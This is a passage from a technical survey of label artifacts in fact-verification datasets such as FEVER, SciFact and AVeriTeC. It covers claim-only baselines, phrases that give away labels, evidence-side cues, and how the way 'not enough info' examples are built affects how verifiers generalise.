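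### The claim-only test on FEVER

The claim-only test compares the accuracy of a classifier trained without evidence with the score for always guessing the most common label. The best possible claim-only accuracy is

Σ p(c) · maxᵧ p(y | c),

where the sum runs over all claims. If every claim appeared equally often with all three labels, no classifier could beat 33.3%. FEVER gives each claim a single label, so its design doesn't cap the score, and the result depends on how well patterns in the training claims carry over to new ones.

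Schuster and colleagues trained BERT, a language model whose pretraining text includes Wikipedia, on FEVER claims alone, and it labeled 61.7% of the development set correctly. Guessing scores 33.3%, because the set has 6,666 claims for each label. NSMN, the best system in their comparison that used evidence, scored 69.7%, only 8 points more than BERT. A simpler system that used evidence scored 52.1%.

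The small gap between BERT and NSMN partly reflects how weak verifiers were at the time. Thorne (2022), in *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims*, ran the same comparison with RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with more pretraining. RoBERTa scored 61.50% with the claim alone and 88.93% with the claim and evidence. The claim-only score barely changed from the earlier comparison, while the score with evidence rose by 19 points. However, the two comparisons probably used different evidence, and cues in the evidence may have helped RoBERTa.

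Many papers drop FEVER's NEI claims and report accuracy on the other two labels, which looks much higher, but guessing then scores 50%. With two labels, RoBERTa scores 79.09% from the claim alone and 92.24% when it also sees the evidence. The claim-only classifier closes 58% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score with two labels, and 42% with three. Thorne concludes that including NEI examples makes the task less dependent on the claim alone.

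### Giveaway phrases and local mutual information

Schuster and colleagues found the cues by ranking two-word phrases in the training claims. Ranking them by p(l | w), the share Poliak and colleagues used for single words, would favour rare phrases. *Maintaining Quality in FEVER Annotation* (Schulte, Binau and Derczynski, 2020) examined 14,320 words and word pairs in FEVER and found that about 85% of them occur with only one label. None of these occurs in more than 1% of claims, so a classifier gains little from any one of them.

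Local mutual information (LMI) also takes frequency into account:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log[p(l | w) / p(l)].

The first factor, p(w, l), is the share of all phrase occurrences in which w appears in a claim with label l. The logarithm measures how much more common the label is among occurrences of w than overall. Strictly, p(l) is also a share of phrase occurrences, but the share of training claims with each label is a reasonable approximation. The claim shares are 0.55 for support, 0.205 for refute and 0.245 for NEI.

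For "did not" and refute, p(l | w) is 0.83. For "worked with" and NEI, it is 0.40. With natural logarithms, the LMI values that Schuster and colleagues report imply the following:

- LMI(did not, refute) ≈ 0.00106 × ln(0.83 / 0.205) ≈ 0.00148
- LMI(worked with, NEI) ≈ 0.00045 × ln(0.40 / 0.245) ≈ 0.00022

The first value is almost seven times the second. Dividing p(w, l) by p(l | w) gives the frequency of each phrase, about 0.0013 for "did not" and 0.0011 for "worked with". These frequencies are similar, so nearly all of the difference comes from how closely each phrase is tied to its label. Most claims with "worked with" are not NEI.

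The table shows some of the top ten phrases for each label. Schuster and colleagues seem to have removed some short words before pairing the rest, which explains phrases like "least one".

| Label | Phrase | LMI × 10⁶, training | p(l \| w), training | p(l \| w), development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refute | did not | 1478 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Refute | yet to | 721 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Refute | unable to | 369 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
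| Support | united states | 271 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Support | least one | 269 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Support | person who | 162 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| NEI | worked with | 221 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| NEI | award winning | 98 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| NEI | finished college | 86 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| NEI | will ferrell | 79 | 0.46 | Does not occur |

Nine of the top ten refute phrases have a p(l | w) of at least 0.78 in training. Most are negations, which annotators added when they altered true claims to make false ones. For the top ten NEI phrases, p(l | w) ranges from 0.35 to 0.68, and the highest LMI among them is below that of the tenth refute phrase. Support phrases also have low LMI values, but this is because more than half of the training claims are supported, so the logarithm in LMI can't exceed 0.60 even for a phrase that occurs only in supported claims. For NEI, the logarithm could reach 1.41, but no phrase in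 the top ten comes close.

NEI phrases also carry over less reliably to new claims. The raw shares in the table's last two columns are hard to compare because the development set has equal numbers of each label, which by itself tends to raise the shares for refute and NEI and lower those for support. Dividing each share by the label's overall frequency makes the comparison fairer. "Worked with" then holds steady, at 1.6 times the base rate in training and 1.7 times in development, but "finished college" falls from 2.8 to 1.3. Three of the top ten NEI phrases are people's names (Wyatt Earp, Will Ferrell and Tim Rice) that never occur in the development set, while all the top-ten phrases for the other two labels do. Schuster and colleagues also correlated p(l | w) between the two sets. For refute and support, the correlation was between 0.8 and 0.5 over roughly the top 50 to 100 phrases, while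 the curve for NEI was less stable.

Some of the NEI phrases match the cues that FEVER's annotation procedure was likely to leave. Articles rarely list everyone a person "worked with", and "finished college" and "award winning" look like details that annotators added. The names probably reflect only which people the annotators happened to write about.

Schulte and colleagues checked FEVER with different measures and also found few cues that separate NEI from support. They drew samples with equal numbers of each label and calculated how often claims containing a given word had that word's most common label. The figure was 86% for "not" and 90% for "only", with refute as the most common label for both, but each word appeared in just 4% of claims. They concluded that FEVER is "somewhat free of superficial artefacts", a much milder verdict than Schuster and colleagues reached.

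Both conclusions can be right, because one concerns single cues and the other concerns what a classifier can do with all of them. A classifier that answered "refute" for every claim with "not" or "only" and "support" for the rest would get about 40% of a balanced set right, if the two words never occurred together. BERT's 61.7% must therefore come largely from combining many weaker cues, or from something other than wording.

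### What the 16.2% figure counts

Schuster and colleagues also estimated how many claims these phrases affect. They searched the development set for the 1,000 phrases with the highest LMI for each label, and counted 34.3% of refuted claims, 32.8% of supported claims and 16.2% of NEI claims as "potentially biased".

Their derivation is loosely worded. They state that 57.6% of the refuted claims contain one of the top refute phrases, that 59.5% of those claims have the refute label, and that 34.3% of refuted claims are therefore affected. This can't be literally true, because all refuted claims have the refute label. The caption of the accompanying chart suggests that the 57.6% is the number of claims with any label that contain a top refute phrase, divided by the size of one class. About 3,840 claims would then contain such a phrase, and about 2,285 of them would be refuted, which is 34.3%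 of the 6,666 refuted claims.

On this reading, about 1,080 of the 6,666 NEI claims contain at least one of the top NEI phrases. A listed phrase can be a weak cue, since even the top ten for NEI include "can be", with a p(l | w) of only 0.35. Its presence therefore doesn't mean that a claim's label is wrong, or that a classifier would get the label right because of it. The other 84% of NEI claims may still contain cues, because the figure leaves out single words, longer patterns, claim length and combinations of weak cues. The comparison between labels is more informative than the percentages themselves and, like the LMI values, indicates that NEI has the fewest obvious giveaways.

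### Claim-only results for each label

A classifier can recognize many more NEI claims than the phrase count suggests. *Language Models as Fact Checkers?* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports results by label for BERT models that never see FEVER's evidence. The table shows two of them. One is trained on the claims in the usual way. The other is a probe designed to draw on facts that BERT learned in pretraining. It hides the name that appears last in the claim, has BERT fill the gap, and then compares the completed sentence with the original.

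| Label | Trained on claims: precision | Recall | F1 | Knowledge probe: precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refute | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Support | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| NEI | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Given only the claim, the trained classifier is 57% accurate, compared with 33% for guessing. Its F1 is lowest on NEI, but only by 5 or 6 points, and it correctly identifies 49% of NEI claims.

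This could be consistent with the weak NEI phrases if the classifier combines many small cues that don't stand out in a ranking of phrases. The classifier could also recognize NEI claims by what they lack. If refuted claims often contain negations and supported claims often have generic wording like "at least one" or "a person who", a claim with neither is more likely to be NEI. A search for NEI phrases would miss this.

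### Stored knowledge and claims that look unverifiable

A good claim-only score may come from facts a model learned in pretraining rather than from artifacts. Schuster and colleagues tested this with InferSent, a simpler classifier without the knowledge BERT gains from Wikipedia. It scored 57.3% with GloVe embeddings, which are word representations learned from a large body of text, and 54.1% with random embeddings. Without the pretrained embeddings, InferSent therefore lost only 3.2 of the 24 points by which it had beaten guessing.

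They concluded that world knowledge is not the main reason for the high scores, and the result supports this for InferSent. It is less decisive for BERT, which scored another 4.4 points higher, because that gain could come from BERT's knowledge or from its better handling of word order and context. A network with random embeddings can also learn some facts from the training claims, so its 54.1% isn't purely the effect of wording.

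The results from Lee and colleagues suggest that stored knowledge matters least for NEI. Their knowledge probe identifies supported claims nearly as well as the trained classifier, but it finds only 15% of NEI claims. This is expected, because knowing facts helps separate true claims from false ones but doesn't show which claims can't be settled from Wikipedia. The probe is crude, however. For example, BERT completed "Tim Roth was born in" with "London", although the claim gave a year. The probe's final step was also trained on FEVER labels, so it may have used some of the same cues as the classifier.

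Another explanation is that some claims look impossible to settle. Thorne and colleagues reserved NEI for claims that are too general or too specific for Wikipedia, and readers can sometimes recognise these without searching. For example, Wikipedia is unlikely to record an obscure person's favourite breakfast. Using this kind of cue is reasonable if E is all of Wikipedia, but it becomes a shortcut when a verifier must judge whether the particular sentences it receives settle the claim.

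The phrase list gives this explanation some support. "Worked with" and "finished college" fit it well because they point to facts that Wikipedia often leaves out, but the names don't fit. Visible unverifiability also can't be a strong cue across the whole class, because NEI is the hardest label to predict from the claim. This cue probably accounts for some of the 49% recall, but these experiments can't separate it from accidental wording.

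### Claim-only scores on other datasets

Scores on other datasets are lower, but we can learn very little about NEI from some of them. The table separates the two-label and three-label results. Guessing means always choosing the most common label. The classifiers and the evidence they received differ from row to row.

| Dataset | Labels | Guessing | Claim only | With evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
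| FEVER, RoBERTa | 3 | 33.3% | 61.5% | 88.9% |
| FEVEROUS | 3 | 56% | 58% | – |
| SciFact | 3 | 41.3% | 44.5% | 75.7% |
| VitaminC, real edits | 3 | 50% | 50% | – |
| FEVER without NEI, RoBERTa | 2 | 50% | 79.1% | 92.2% |
| FaVIQ, ambiguous questions | 2 | 50% | 51.3% | 64.9% |
| FaVIQ, ordinary questions | 2 | 50.3% | 59.4% | 74.6% |

Aly and colleagues took the FEVEROUS result as a sign that the dataset has few claim-side artifacts, and they found no strong association between single words and labels. This is good evidence that there are few artifacts in support and refute claims, which make up 95% of the dataset. But a classifier that recognized every NEI claim from its wording and answered "support" for all other claims would score only 61%, so an accuracy of 58% is possible whether the NEI cues are useless or quite strong.

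The SciFact classifier beat guessing by about 10 claims out of 300, which could be due to chance. Wadden and colleagues took this as reassurance that their hand-written negations did not reveal the label. But the classifier was trained on only 809 claims, compared with 145,449 in FEVER, so it may have missed cues it would have learned from a larger dataset.

VitaminC's low score follows from its design. Each claim from a real edit appears under two different labels, and a claim-only classifier gives the same answer both times, so it can be right at most half the time. Schuster and colleagues measured exactly 50%. This rules out a claim-only shortcut for the task as a whole, but the score would also be 50% if a claim's wording revealed whether its second evidence sentence is neutral or refuting. Checking for that cue would require leaving out the supporting pairs and testing whether a claim-only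 classifier can separate the rest.

*FAVIQ* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2022) builds claims from ambiguous questions that people typed into Google, such as when the first "Fast and Furious" film was created. It was filmed in 2000 and released in 2001. Matching each meaning of "created" with its own date gives two true claims, and swapping the dates gives two false ones. A language model turned the question-answer pairs into sentences. "Filmed", "released", "2000" and "2001" each appear in one true claim and one false claim, so no single word reveals the label. A claim-only classifier built on BART, another pretrained language model, scored 51.3% on these claims, compared with 79% on two-label FEVER.

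Park and colleagues also made claims from ordinary questions, using a question-answering program's mistakes as the wrong answers. The claim-only score rose to 59.4%, possibly because the program's mistakes have something in common. They acknowledged that this procedure might introduce bias. FaVIQ has 188,000 claims but no NEI label, so it shows how to remove cues that separate true claims from false ones but doesn't address the NEI problem. Park and colleagues suggested that questions without an answer could supply NEI claims in future.

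Claims from fact-checking organizations can also contain strong cues. Thorne trained RoBERTa on MultiFC and LIAR-Plus, two collections of claims that people actually made. On MultiFC, the model scored 46.02% with the claim alone and 44.83% with the claim and its accompanying text. On LIAR-Plus, it scored 28.74% with the claim alone and 20.48% with both. The accompanying text in these collections isn't always evidence, so including it may make prediction harder. Thorne argues that the cues in these collections reflect political viewpoints and fact-checkers' choices about what to investigate, whereas FEVER's cues come from annotators' imaginations.

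AVeriTeC also consists of such claims, but the available comparison tests what a model already knows. According to *ClaimCheck* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 53.2% on the four-label development set without evidence, and the best system with evidence scored 75.2%. Always answering "refuted" would score 66% on the 100 training claims that *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* sampled in proportion to their labels. If the development set has a similar mix of labels, GPT-4o did worse than it would have by always answering "refuted". GPT-4o hadn't learned the patterns in AVeriTeC's claims, so its score shows the limits of stored knowledge but not whether "not enough evidence" claims have recognizable wording.

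### What a claim-only score implies about full verifiers

Like a high hypothesis-only score, a high claim-only score shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a verifier with access to evidence uses it. On FEVER, RoBERTa's rise from 61.50% with the claim alone to 88.93% with evidence shows that the full model used the evidence. It doesn't show how the model reached its verdict on claims that it could have classified with or without the evidence.

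Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that if the evidence is deleted from a trained verifier's input, its answer is hard to interpret, because the input is unlike anything the model saw in training. They instead replaced one part of the input with text from another example and checked whether the prediction changed. In natural language inference, a random premise makes the correct label neutral, so a model that still answers "entailment" or "contradiction" is probably ignoring the premise. Across ten datasets, they found that models' reliance on cues in one part of the input depended mainly on the dataset, and that some models did not use the cues available to them.

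This test can't show whether a model's NEI predictions rely on the claim. It uses only examples that the model did not label neutral, and the model passes if it predicts neutral after the swap. A claim that the model labels NEI because of its wording would therefore never enter the test. A model could also pass by detecting that the new text is about a different topic.

Swapping in evidence with a known label is a more direct way to check whether the evidence affects the verdict. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) does this with FEVER claims. A classifier that drew its verdict only from a model's representation of the evidence text was about 44% accurate. When the evidence changed, its verdict matched the new evidence about 46% of the time and stayed at the original label about 23% of the time. Adding the claim's representation raised accuracy but made for a weaker test of the evidence's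 effect.

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) selected examples where models should be most likely to rely on shortcuts, namely those that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had classified correctly. They then rewrote the context by hand so that a different label became correct. A RoBERTa model that relied only on the hypothesis would get all of these wrong. On the 300 SNLI examples, the RoBERTa model given the full input got about 73% right, while a word-counting model given the same input got 16%.

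RoBERTa did much worse when the original label was neutral and the rewritten premise entailed the hypothesis, getting only 42% right, compared with 76% to 90% in the other five directions. Wording typical of neutral hypotheses may have kept the model from recognizing support. The equivalent error in fact verification would be an NEI verdict on a claim that the evidence supports. Each direction has only 50 examples, and the rewritten entailments may have needed harder inferences, so the result is a reason to test verifiers for this error rather than proof that they make it.

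## How much the evidence text reveals about the label

A verifier can change its verdict whenever the evidence changes without checking whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim. It may respond only to whether the evidence field is empty, how long the evidence is, or whether the evidence and claim share a topic. These properties become cues for NEI when a dataset's builders choose evidence for NEI examples differently from evidence for other examples.

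### Cues in the evidence alone and cues in the pairing

Some cues to the label are visible without the claim. The most obvious is an empty field or a fixed string such as "no evidence". Length is another, since a placeholder or a single sampled sentence is shorter than evidence that joins several sentences. Position on the page can also matter. *Claim Verification using a Multi-GAN based Model* (2021) notes that most FEVER evidence comes from the first few lines of a Wikipedia page. Opening sentences usually define their subject, so a verifier may be able to distinguish sentences from further down even without being given their position.

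Other cues appear only when a model is given both the claim and the evidence. A random passage is usually about a different topic from the claim, and this mismatch reveals its label. Among passages on the right topic, the number of words shared with the claim may differ by label. A classifier given only the evidence can't detect either cue, so a low score doesn't show that a dataset's evidence is free of artifacts.

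### Claim coverage

Claim coverage measures overlap as the share of the claim's words that also occur in the evidence:

coverage(c, E) = |W(c) ∩ W(E)| / |W(c)|,

where W is the set of distinct words in a text, here without articles, prepositions and forms of "to be". The claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA has nine such words. Wikipedia's sentence about the riots contains "Rodney", "King", "riots" and "county", so its coverage is 4/9, or 0.44. The sentence about Los Angeles County also has a coverage of 4/9, from "most", "populous", "county" and "USA". Together they cover 7/9, or 0.78. "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" covers none of the nine words.

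In this example, coverage rises as the evidence becomes sufficient, but the two do not always rise together. Adding "not" to the sentence about the county would make the evidence refute the claim but leave coverage at 0.78. Long passages also tend to cover more words by chance. Still, off-topic passages are easy to identify by their low coverage. In the 2026 audit by Qiu and colleagues, random passages were nearly as long as hard insufficient evidence (182 and 217 tokens on average), but their coverage was 0.09, compared with 0.48 for the hard insufficient evidence.

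### Why training cannot choose between the rules

The first five rows of this invented dataset are the training set. The last two come in later.

| Row | Claim | Evidence | Words in evidence | Coverage | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Oslo is the capital of Norway. | Oslo is the capital and largest city of Norway. | 9 | 1.00 | Support |
| 2 | The Danube flows into the Baltic Sea. | The Danube flows through ten countries to the Black Sea. | 10 | 0.75 | Refute |
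| 3 | Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes. | Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1911. | 9 | 0.83 | Support |
| 4 | Mozart owned a pet starling. | No evidence found. | 3 | 0 | NEI |
| 5 | The Danube flows through Vienna. | No evidence found. | 3 | 0 | NEI |
| 6 | Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes. | Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903. | 8 | 0.67 | NEI |
| 7 | Oslo is the capital of Norway. | Oslo lies south of Trondheim, a former capital of Norway. | 10 | 1.00 | NEI |

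Suppose one rule judges whether the evidence is sufficient, and another answers NEI if the evidence is shorter than five words. Both separate support from refute in the same way. The training error of a rule h is the share of examples it gets wrong:

error(h) = (1/n) Σ 1[h(cᵢ, Eᵢ) ≠ yᵢ].

Both rules have zero error on rows 1 to 5, and more examples of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between them. The rule a model learns therefore depends on its design and training procedure, and counting words is a much simpler computation than working out what a claim requires.

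The length shortcut may even have the lower error, because a model that is still learning to compare claims with passages will make mistakes. If comparison gets 95% of the NEI examples right and predicting from length gets all of them right, training favours length.

Row 6 adds a related but incomplete passage. Because the passage has eight words, the length rule labels it support or refute, which raises the rule's error to 1/6. The sufficiency rule still makes no errors. Verifiers that Qiu and colleagues trained only on placeholders failed on related evidence in the same way.

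Row 6 rules out the length rule, but not every shortcut. "Answer NEI if coverage is below 0.7" fits all six rows, because the near miss covers 0.67 of its claim and the lowest coverage among the decided examples is 0.75. Row 7 rules this out too, because its passage covers the whole claim but is still insufficient. Even then, answering NEI whenever the evidence is shorter than five words or contains the word "a" gets all seven rows right.

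### FEVER's random and nearest-page sentences

FEVER's own baseline experiment showed this problem in 2018. NEI claims had no evidence, so Thorne and colleagues made two versions of the training data. One paired each NEI claim with a random sentence from Wikipedia, and the other paired it with a sentence from the page that their search component ranked closest to the claim. They trained a decomposable attention model, which matches words in the claim with words in the evidence, on each version.

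| Source of NEI training evidence | Accuracy with gold evidence | Full system, label only | Full system, evidence required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sentence | 88.00% | 50.37% | 23.53% |
| Sentence from nearest page | 80.82% | 52.09% | 32.57% |

In the first test, the model received the annotators' sentences for support and refute claims. NEI claims have no such sentences, so the test presumably used sampled ones there too, which made the NEI examples easier under random sampling. If the two versions did equally well on support and refute claims, the 7-point gap would mean a difference of about 22 points in NEI recall, since each label makes up a third of the set.

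Thorne and colleagues also replaced the selected sentences with whole documents. The model trained on random sentences still had near-perfect NEI recall, but its accuracy fell to 69.05%. Identifying every NEI claim and guessing at random between support and refutation for the rest would give 66.7% accuracy, so the model could detect NEI almost perfectly while barely being able to tell support from refutation.

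The full system finds its own evidence by retrieving the five closest pages, picking the five sentences most similar to the claim and joining them. NEI claims are therefore paired with related text, but the model trained on random sentences had no such pairs in its training data. Thorne and colleagues inspected the errors and found that random sampling lowered NEI recall because the model misclassified related but uninformative sentences as support or refutation.

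The size of the reversal depends on the scoring. Nearest-page sampling leads by less than 2 points when only the label counts, and by 9 when support and refute verdicts also need correct evidence. The difference between the two scores is the share of claims on which a model picked the right side without complete evidence, which is 26.8% for random sampling and 19.5% for nearest-page sampling. The search had missed complete annotated evidence for 55.8% of support and refute claims, or about 37% of all claims. The models therefore chose the annotated side on roughly 72% (random) and 52% (nearest-page) of those claims. Some of these verdicts may have rested on valid evidence that annotators overlooked, but many were made on text for which the right answer was NEI, and label-only scoring still counts them as correct.

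These numbers also put a rough upper limit on NEI recall. The stricter score counts correct NEI verdicts plus correct support and refute verdicts with complete evidence. Support and refute claims with complete evidence make up about 29.5% of the set. If the models did at least as well on these claims as on those with incomplete evidence, NEI recall was at most about 7% with random sampling and 51% with nearest-page sampling.

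Nearest-page sampling was better, but it didn't produce a good verifier. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) explains that a system that answers NEI to every claim scores 33.33% even when evidence is required, because NEI verdicts need none. Both versions scored below that. The reversal was also much weaker in the second, simpler model that Thorne and colleagues tested. With gold evidence, random sampling beat nearest-page sampling by almost 9 points in that model. In the full system, nearest-page sampling led by about 1 point when only the label counted, but random sampling still led by 0.4 points when evidence was required.

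Related text also causes errors in a recent language model that was not trained on these sampled sentences. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* tested a 9-billion-parameter model on claims from FEVER and its adversarial successor, first with small stores of 46 and 52 passages and then with about twenty million Wikipedia passages. The small stores contained only passages that annotators had selected as evidence, so for an NEI claim the model mostly saw passages selected for other claims. With the larger store, accuracy dropped because the model did worse on NEI claims. Part of the drop could come from evidence that the annotators missed.

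### Word overlap by label

Even when the evidence is related to the claim, FEVER's labels differ in how many words the two share. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, report average token overlap of 69% for supported claims, 59% for refuted claims and 54% for NEI claims. They attribute the high overlap to annotators writing claims from Wikipedia sentences, and warn that models may learn from overlap and generalize poorly.

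The gap in overlap between support and refute is twice the gap between refute and NEI, so overlap is more useful for recognizing support than insufficiency. This fits the way annotators made the claims, since a paraphrase keeps most of its source's words, while a substitution introduces a new name or place. A rule based on overlap would therefore tend to mislabel hard cases of insufficient evidence as support.

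These averages don't show how accurate such a rule would be, because that depends on how much overlap varies within each label. The NEI figure also depends on which text fills the empty field. An overlap of 54% suggests that the text is related to the claim, because random sentences would share far fewer words with it.

### Classifiers that see only the evidence

The counterpart of the claim-only test is a classifier that sees only the evidence. Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, trained such classifiers on evidence for claims that the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes had rated. The evidence for each claim was the text snippets from its top ten Google results, excluding results from the site that had rated it. The table shows their BERT scores as macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label.

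| Input to BERT | PolitiFact, 6 labels | Snopes, 5 labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim only | 0.282 | 0.312 |
| Evidence only | 0.359 | 0.321 |
| Claim and evidence | 0.292 | 0.313 |

On PolitiFact, BERT did best when it was given only the evidence, and two simpler models did about equally well with and without the claim. Hansen and colleagues conclude that search results for true and false claims differ in ways a model can exploit. They point out that "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" could return the same evidence, so a model given only the evidence would have to get one of them wrong.

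The signal may come partly from snippets of other outlets' fact-checks, which may state the verdict. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) separated this leaked evidence from the rest. On Snopes claims without leaks, a BERT model given only the claim beat one given only the evidence, but on PolitiFact the evidence-only model was well ahead. Style may also contribute. *Automatic Fake News Detection* (2022), which shares its main title with the earlier paper by Hansen and colleagues, found that models relied on features typical of fake news. Inserting invented statements into otherwise truthful evidence had little effect on the models' output.

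This research concerns whether a claim is true, so it reveals little about NEI. Hansen and colleagues removed Snopes claims rated "unproven", the closest label to NEI. Qiu and colleagues ran a more relevant test on part of FEVER, where the NEI evidence consisted of near misses with high word overlap. A word-counting classifier had an NEI F1 of 0.31 from the evidence alone and 0.37 from the claim and evidence. A classifier that used only length and overlap reached 0.41. With three equally common labels, always answering NEI would give 0.50, so these scores don't show a strong cue. When placeholders replaced the near misses in both training and testing, the word-counting classifier had an F1 of 1.00 from the claim and evidence.

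### Deleting evidence or dropping the label

Some developers avoid FEVER's empty evidence fields for "not enough info" (NEI) claims by leaving out the NEI class, as in *Claim Verification using a Multi-GAN based Model*. This prevents the system from learning a shortcut for NEI, but it also prevents the system from outputting NEI.

FEVEROUS keeps the NEI class, and Aly and colleagues made extra NEI training examples by deleting evidence. Adding these examples raised their verifier's NEI F1 from 0.09 to 0.34, which is still poor, and lowered F1 on each of the other labels by only 0.01. Recognizing traces of deletion wouldn't have helped on the development set, which contained the evidence that annotators had attached to NEI claims. The verifier may have become better at detecting missing information, or it may simply have benefited from more training examples of a rare label.

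### AVeriTeC's fixed answer

AVeriTeC marks unanswered questions with the fixed text "No answer could be found." This text would predict the "not enough evidence" label if unanswered questions were concentrated in claims with that label. The training set has 3,068 claims with an average of 2.6 questions each. If about 4% of these questions are unanswered, as in the whole dataset, that makes about 320 unanswered questions, compared with about 280 claims labelled "not enough evidence". With these totals, nearly every such claim could contain the fixed text, or most of the unanswered questions could belong to claims with other labels. There seems to be no published count of unanswered questions by label.

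The baseline results from Schlichtkrull and colleagues are compatible with a strong cue in the evidence text. Their system labels each question-answer pair as supporting, refuting or irrelevant, and returns "not enough evidence" if every pair is irrelevant. Its F1 on that label was 0.59 with the annotators' pairs and 0.16 with pairs from its own search, while F1 on the other three labels fell by only 0.05 to 0.07. The system writes its questions to fit sentences it has already found, so the fixed text never appears in its own pairs. The loss of that cue could explain the drop, but the search could also have returned related sentences that the system mistook for support or refutation.

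In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave the annotators' pairs to a panel of three language models without training them on AVeriTeC. The development set has only 35 claims labelled "not enough evidence". The panel chose that label for 24 of them, "conflicting" for 5, and support or refute for the other 6. If the fixed text appears in the evidence for most of these claims, it didn't always determine the panel's verdict. A model trained on AVeriTeC could rely on it more. To test this, one could replace the fixed text with a related but uninformative answer and see whether the model still returns "not enough evidence".

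## How trained verifiers respond when insufficiency is built differently

FEVER's sampling experiment compared two sources of text for NEI claims. In May 2026, Qiu and colleagues extended the comparison to five ways of building NEI examples, using claims from SciFact. They trained a separate verifier on each version and tested every verifier on all five. The support and refute examples stayed comparable across versions.

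The NEI-CAP protocol adds two fields to each example. One records the construction family, and the other groups all versions of a claim so that they stay in the same split. The verifier receives neither field as input. Without the grouping, it could memorize a claim's label in training and then be tested on the same claim with different evidence.

### The five construction families

Each test set has 177 examples: 76 support, 40 refute and 61 NEI. Only the evidence for the NEI examples changes between sets. Qiu and colleagues found near misses by searching with BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, and keeping passages that did not seem to settle the claim.

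| Family | Evidence | Average tokens | Claim coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Placeholder | An empty or fixed "no evidence" marker | 2 | 0.01 |
| Position-biased | Non-decisive sentences from predictable places in a document | 22 | 0.17 |
| Random | Text from unrelated claims or documents | 182 | 0.09 |
| Cited | Text from a cited document that is not the decisive evidence | 212 | 0.43 |
| Near miss | High-ranking BM25 results that don't settle the claim | 225 | 0.54 |
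| Support and refute examples | Decisive evidence | 265 | 0.67 |

Qiu and colleagues report separate averages for the placeholder and random families. The other rows were calculated by subtraction from their averages for whole test sets.

The position-biased family is supposed to expose cues from a sentence's place in its document. But its evidence is less than a tenth as long as the decisive evidence, so a verifier could recognize it by length alone. The cited and near-miss families come closest to decisive evidence on both measures, and Qiu and colleagues treat these two as hard.

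### Checking the hard examples by hand

Two annotators reviewed 250 candidates from the near-miss and cited families, because a search that favours shared words can return a passage that settles the claim. They judged that 14 passages supported the claim and 13 refuted it, so 10.8% of the candidates had the wrong label. They classed 195 of the other 223 as hard, and most of the rest were about an unrelated topic.

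The annotators agreed on 94.8% of decisions about whether an example was valid (κ = 0.743). They agreed much less on what kind of insufficiency a hard example showed, such as a broad match in topic or partial evidence (κ = 0.363). So the audit can support a claim about hard examples in general, but not a ranking of the kinds of insufficiency.

Of the 195 hard examples, 54 were in the test split, and these make up the human-checked test. The larger near-miss and cited test sets, with 61 NEI examples each, still contain unchecked labels. If 10.8% of those are also wrong, a perfect verifier would label about 54 of the 61 as NEI and score an NEI-F1 of 0.94. So wrong labels can lower the scores on these sets a little, but they can't explain a score near zero.

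### Training on one family and testing on another

The main verifier is DeBERTa-v3-base, a successor to BERT that reads the claim and the evidence together. The table shows its NEI-F1, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds. A verifier that always answered NEI would score 0.51.

| Trained on | Placeholder test | Position-biased test | Random test | Cited test | Near-miss test |
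| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Position-biased | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.294 | 0.445 |
| Cited | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.578 | 0.508 |
| Near miss | 0.725 | 0.652 | 0.676 | 0.561 | 0.675 |

After training on placeholders, DeBERTa identified every placeholder and mislabelled none of the decided examples as NEI. On the near-miss and cited tests, it never predicted NEI. Qiu and colleagues repeated this comparison with five seeds each for DeBERTa, RoBERTa and SciBERT, a BERT model pretrained on scientific papers. All 15 runs scored 1.000 on placeholders and 0.000 on both the near-miss and cited tests.

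The human-checked cases rule out wrong labels as the cause.

| DeBERTa trained on | NEI recall | False support | False refute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near miss | 0.691 | 0.142 | 0.167 |
| Cited | 0.679 | 0.074 | 0.247 |
| Random | 0.216 | 0.574 | 0.210 |
| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.870 | 0.130 |
| Position-biased | 0.000 | 0.907 | 0.093 |

There are only 54 cases, but the differences are large. Recall was zero after placeholder training, with a 95% confidence interval that ends at 0.066, while the interval after near-miss training starts at 0.593. RoBERTa and SciBERT also had zero recall after placeholder training. SciBERT did better than DeBERTa after training on the hard families, with a recall of 0.838 for near misses and 0.875 for cited evidence, perhaps because it was pretrained on more scientific writing.

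The random-passage result matters most for real datasets because sampling unrelated text is an obvious way to fill FEVER's empty fields, while few people would deliberately train a verifier on nothing but "no evidence" markers. After training on random passages, DeBERTa recognized them almost perfectly, but it missed nearly four out of five human-checked hard cases and labelled most of them supported.

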